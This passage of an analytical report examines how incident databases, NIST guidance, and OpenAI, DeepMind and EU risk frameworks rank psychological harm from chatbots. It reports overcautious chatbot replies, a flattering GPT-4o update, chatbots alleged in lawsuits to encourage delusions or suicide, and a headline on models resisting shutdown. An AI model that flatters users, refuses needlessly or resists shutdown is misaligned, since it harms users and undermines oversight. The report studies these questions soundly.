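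VERA-MH partly guards against this by scoring whether the chatbot is supportive. But when the judge finds no suicide risk in a conversation, it marks the conversation as not relevant and stops. A chatbot that gave a crisis number to everyone who mentioned a bad day would probably lose no marks with the 10 personas who aren't at risk. ImpactBench handles this better because it scores helpful behaviour separately from harmful behaviour, so a chatbot that refused every request would avoid many harms but score badly on helpfulness.

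VERA-MH's simulated users could provide another measure. Belli and colleagues instructed them to leave if they no longer expected useful replies, and many left in apparent frustration. If real users leave for similar reasons, counting these exits would give developers a rough indication of whether the chatbot was turning people away.

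## How missing records affect safety priorities

Governments and companies can't work on every AI risk at once, so they rank the risks, partly using records of past harm. If distress and humiliation rarely enter those records, these harms could rank lower than they should. It is hard to tell whether this has happened, because the most influential lists of AI risks aren't based on counts of past cases.

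### From records to priorities

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which it is now revising. One chapter, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It advises organisations to give the most urgent attention to the risks they judge highest. Another, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), includes these steps:

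1. Estimate the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, using past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, outside feedback or other data.
2. Choose ways to measure the risks, starting with the most significant.
3. Document any risks that the organisation will not or cannot measure.

An organisation that judges a harm unlikely because it finds few reports of it may put off measuring it, so the evidence stays limited. NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk doesn't mean the risk is high or low. But an organisation could comply with the third step by writing "not measurable" next to psychological harm and doing nothing further.

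Researchers use counts in a similar way. Li and colleagues judge a harm's priority by how common it is among their 499 incidents and by who is at risk. They concede that their data probably misrepresent how common each harm is, and that sensational harms such as deepfake impersonation may be over-reported. Cases of fake pornography made psychological harm common enough in their data to be among the harms their recommendations address, although they found almost no cases of addiction or over-reliance.

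Some rankings ignore the number of incidents. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) used 816 expert annotations of AIAAIC incidents and ordered nine groups by how serious it is to harm them, from artists (least serious) to the general public (most serious). Each harm category's score, between 0 and 1, depends on the average position of the groups it harmed. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, while physical and psychological harm tied at 0.73.

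Under-reporting doesn't lower a category's score here unless it affects some groups more than others. The score also doesn't account for how severe the harm was, so a death and a brief upset count equally if they happen to members of the same group. Small changes to the order of the groups barely altered the ranking, but across all possible orders, the score for psychological harm ranged from 0.19 to 0.80.

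### How counts can reverse a ranking

Suppose that harm A is rare and grave, while harm B is common and mild.

| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| True number of cases | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Share that reaches the database | 80% | 0.001% |
| Recorded cases | 80 | 10 |

An official who ranks by recorded cases puts A ahead by 80 to 10. Allowing for severity widens the gap, because each case of B is mild. But the total burden is the true number of cases multiplied by their average severity, so B is the greater burden if

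severity of one case of B / severity of one case of A > 100 / 1,000,000 = 1/10,000.

If each case of A is the death of a healthy 20-year-old who would have lived to 80, the loss is 60 healthy years, and a ten-thousandth of that is 0.006 years, or about two days. Using the disability weight for mild anxiety disorder, this equals about ten weeks of the disorder. If cases of B are as severe as mild anxiety disorder, B is the greater burden when they last longer than ten weeks on average. If they last a single day, A's burden is about 73 times as great, so the official's ranking is correct even though the reasoning behind it is wrong.

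Dividing the counts by their recording rates would correct them, but nobody knows the rate for diffuse harm. If B's true rate could be up to ten times higher or lower than 0.001 percent, its ten entries could represent anything from 100,000 to 10 million cases. The break-even duration would range from two years to about a week.

Small counts are also sensitive to publicity. One magazine feature that prompted ten more reports would double B's total. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), AIID editor Daniel Atherton attributes part of the rise in recorded incidents to greater media scrutiny. Reports of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, while reports in the category that includes chatbot delusions rose. This might reflect a real change in harm, or journalists might have shifted their coverage to a newer topic.

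### Which risks can hold up a release

A company's priorities are clearest in the conditions that would stop it from releasing a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties release to three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that crosses a "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that crosses a "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the first model to reach the Critical level, which it did in cybersecurity, and the stronger safeguards this required.

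OpenAI did not choose these areas by counting cases. It notes that some safeguards may have to address harms that have never happened. To make the list, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria, which can be tried on chatbots that reinforce delusions:

- **Plausible.** There must be a causal path to severe harm. Case reports suggest one, but none has proved that a chatbot caused a delusion.
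- **Measurable.** Tests must closely track the potential for severe harm. Several tests cover replies to delusional users, but nobody has shown that their scores predict harm.
- **Severe.** The harm must involve thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Thousands of psychotic breakdowns might qualify, if anyone could show that chatbots had caused them.
- **New.** The outcome must have been out of reach with earlier tools, such as those of 2021. This is debatable, since people developed delusions long before chatbots.
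- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People must feel the harm immediately, or there must be no feasible remedy. Delusions can take weeks to develop and a company can withdraw a model, so this criterion is probably not met.

Better records could help with the first three criteria, but probably not with the last. Ordinary distress would fail the severity test however many people felt it, because the definition covers only death, grave injury and economic damage. OpenAI set this high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. In the same version, it removed persuasion from the framework but continued to study its models' effects on emotional wellbeing outside it.

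The framework may change, as OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's November account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, still focuses on containing models, testing their alignment, monitoring them and preventing misuse.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, misalignment and "harmful manipulation". According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the last category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. That might include an election campaign built on fake videos, but probably not a man who gradually gives up his friends for a companion chatbot, because nobody is misusing the chatbot.

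Google DeepMind (2026) calls its threshold for manipulation exploratory. Its researchers test for the risk by recording participants' attitudes, randomly assigning each person to an AI or non-AI condition, and then measuring their attitudes again, along with their behaviour. This method gives more direct evidence about people than a test with simulated users, but it measures persuasion rather than distress.

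### Systemic risks in the EU code

The EU's code of practice for the most capable models addresses psychological harm more explicitly. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, using a list of examples that includes "public mental health" and non-consensual intimate images.

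Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk they identify, and they may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The code suggests incident databases as one source of evidence, along with surveys and interviews with vulnerable groups, so a company that followed all its suggestions would not depend on news reports. The code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, which gives a regulator grounds to object if a company treats missing data as evidence of safety.

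Other parts of the code make it easier to leave out diffuse harm. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a company could exclude dependence by arguing that older, cheaper chatbots can cause it too. One suggested format for a risk estimate combines a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, and putting distress in that format would require a contested estimate of its monetary value. Signatories may use words such as "moderate" instead.

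A risk can be on the compulsory list and still have no threshold for action. The code requires measurable risk tiers for all four compulsory risks, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how the company complies, sets out tiers for only three. It gives none for harmful manipulation, where it calls the approach "exploratory", on the grounds that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be true, but monitoring can't delay a model's release if it only starts afterwards.

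### Lawsuits, legislation and product changes

Psychological harm has still attracted much attention, mostly through channels other than incident databases. Tech Policy Press reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

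Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, after lawsuits and questions from regulators. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits, and Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October. The litigation may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but the order of events doesn't show how much.

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in American states in 2026, 16 of which became law.

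Complaints on social media were enough to make OpenAI withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, which is perhaps the best evidence that countable injuries are not the only ones that matter. Later that year, an update to ChatGPT's default model reduced unsatisfactory replies to distressed users by 65 to 80 percent, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

Spending on each risk would show more about priorities than a list of lawsuits does, but the available figures on effort are hard to compare. For example, OpenAI's 170 clinical advisers and the computing overhead of its new monitoring, which Constantin puts at about 20 percent, have no common unit, so they can't show which risk received more effort.

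### Whether deaths crowd out ordinary distress

Some kinds of psychological harm may get more attention than others. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most evaluations of AI in mental health have focused on emergencies, so less is known about other conversations. OpenAI developed the benchmark with more than 80 licensed experts to cover a wider range of conversations, including those about everyday stress and difficult relationships.

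Emergencies are easier to act on because a death has a date, and the family may be able to sue. The statistics California requires on companion chatbots also cover only crises.

ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so the million cases of harm B in the ranking example would be about one user in a thousand. If the chatbot caused each of them distress equivalent to ten weeks of mild anxiety disorder, the total burden would match that of 100 deaths at age 20. Trials of the usual size would miss an effect that rare, so present evidence isn't enough to tell whether the emphasis on deaths is a mistake.

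The emphasis is partly practical, because developers can recognise a reply that encourages suicide and train the model not to repeat it. It is much less clear what they should change to make a million users slightly less anxious.

### Whether catastrophes should come first

Some people would put catastrophic risks first regardless of incident counts. Suppose AI creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, ten times the toll of harm A if its 100 deaths also occur each year. The database would contain no cases of this disaster until it was too late to prevent it.

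This is a strong argument against ranking by counts, but the conclusion depends on the assumed probability. If the probability were 1 in 100,000, the expected toll would be ten deaths a year, and harm A would rank first. Such probabilities come from judgement and may be no better known than the number of people chatbots make anxious.

Supporters can reply that expected deaths understate the difference. A company can withdraw a harmful chatbot and learn from its mistake, while a large enough disaster might leave no chance to recover. Li and colleagues accept that some work on threats to humanity's survival is essential, but they stress harms that have already occurred because these are likely to continue and may add up to something more severe, such as damage to democracy.

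Preventing catastrophes and measuring distress compete less than the dispute suggests. A biosecurity specialist can't easily do a clinical psychologist's job, and a yearly survey of users would take few resources from work on weapons. Executives' attention and testing time before a release are scarcer. The argument justifies giving catastrophes priority for both, but not leaving distress unmeasured.

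### The danger of overstating harm

Efforts to correct for missing records can go too far. The psychologist Nick Haslam argued in 2016 that his field's concepts of harm, including trauma and bullying, had expanded to cover milder cases. A similar expansion could distort the ranking example. Suppose an analyst broadens harm B to include every frustrating conversation, and the number of cases rises from one million to ten million. If the analyst keeps the old average severity, the estimated burden grows tenfold even though nobody is worse off.

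New technologies have prompted exaggerated fears before. In 2020, the psychologist Amy Orben described similar worries about radio, television, video games and social media. One of her examples is a 1941 study that classed more than half of its child subjects as severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. That history is a reason to ask for good evidence about chatbots, but it doesn't show that fears about them are wrong.

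Exaggerating psychological harm can make people doubt genuine videos, make chatbots overcautious, and lead to restrictions that take a useful source of support away from lonely people. An estimate of unrecorded harm should therefore give a range, use a fixed definition, and count benefits as well.

### Documented and plausible effects on decisions

The documented decisions, such as the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update and Character.AI's restrictions on minors, mostly show how companies respond when evidence of harm reaches them. None of the decisions above is a documented case of an organisation neglecting a psychological harm because records were missing. OpenAI deliberately excluded persuasion and documented the decision, but based it on the severity and kind of harm.

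Sparse records plausibly lead some organisations to underestimate how likely diffuse harm is. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because the result would be surveys and tests that were never created. The emphasis on emergencies is better documented, but missing records are only one possible cause. Developers might still prioritise suicide risk even if they knew exactly how many users were mildly distressed.

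The EU's AI Office is well placed to look for this effect. Before releasing a model, signatories to the European Commission's code must explain to the office in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Officials could check which companies considered public mental health, what evidence they used, and whether they treated a lack of reports as a sign of low risk. The office has already discussed with signatories how data on real-world use could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

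MIT's incident tracker had no category for psychological harm until recently. Outside researchers could compare how organisations that use the tracker ranked psychological harm before and after the category was added. If psychological harm rose in their rankings but not in those of similar organisations that don't use the tracker, the missing category had probably affected priorities. The comparison group is necessary because lawsuits and news coverage in the same months could have raised concern everywhere.
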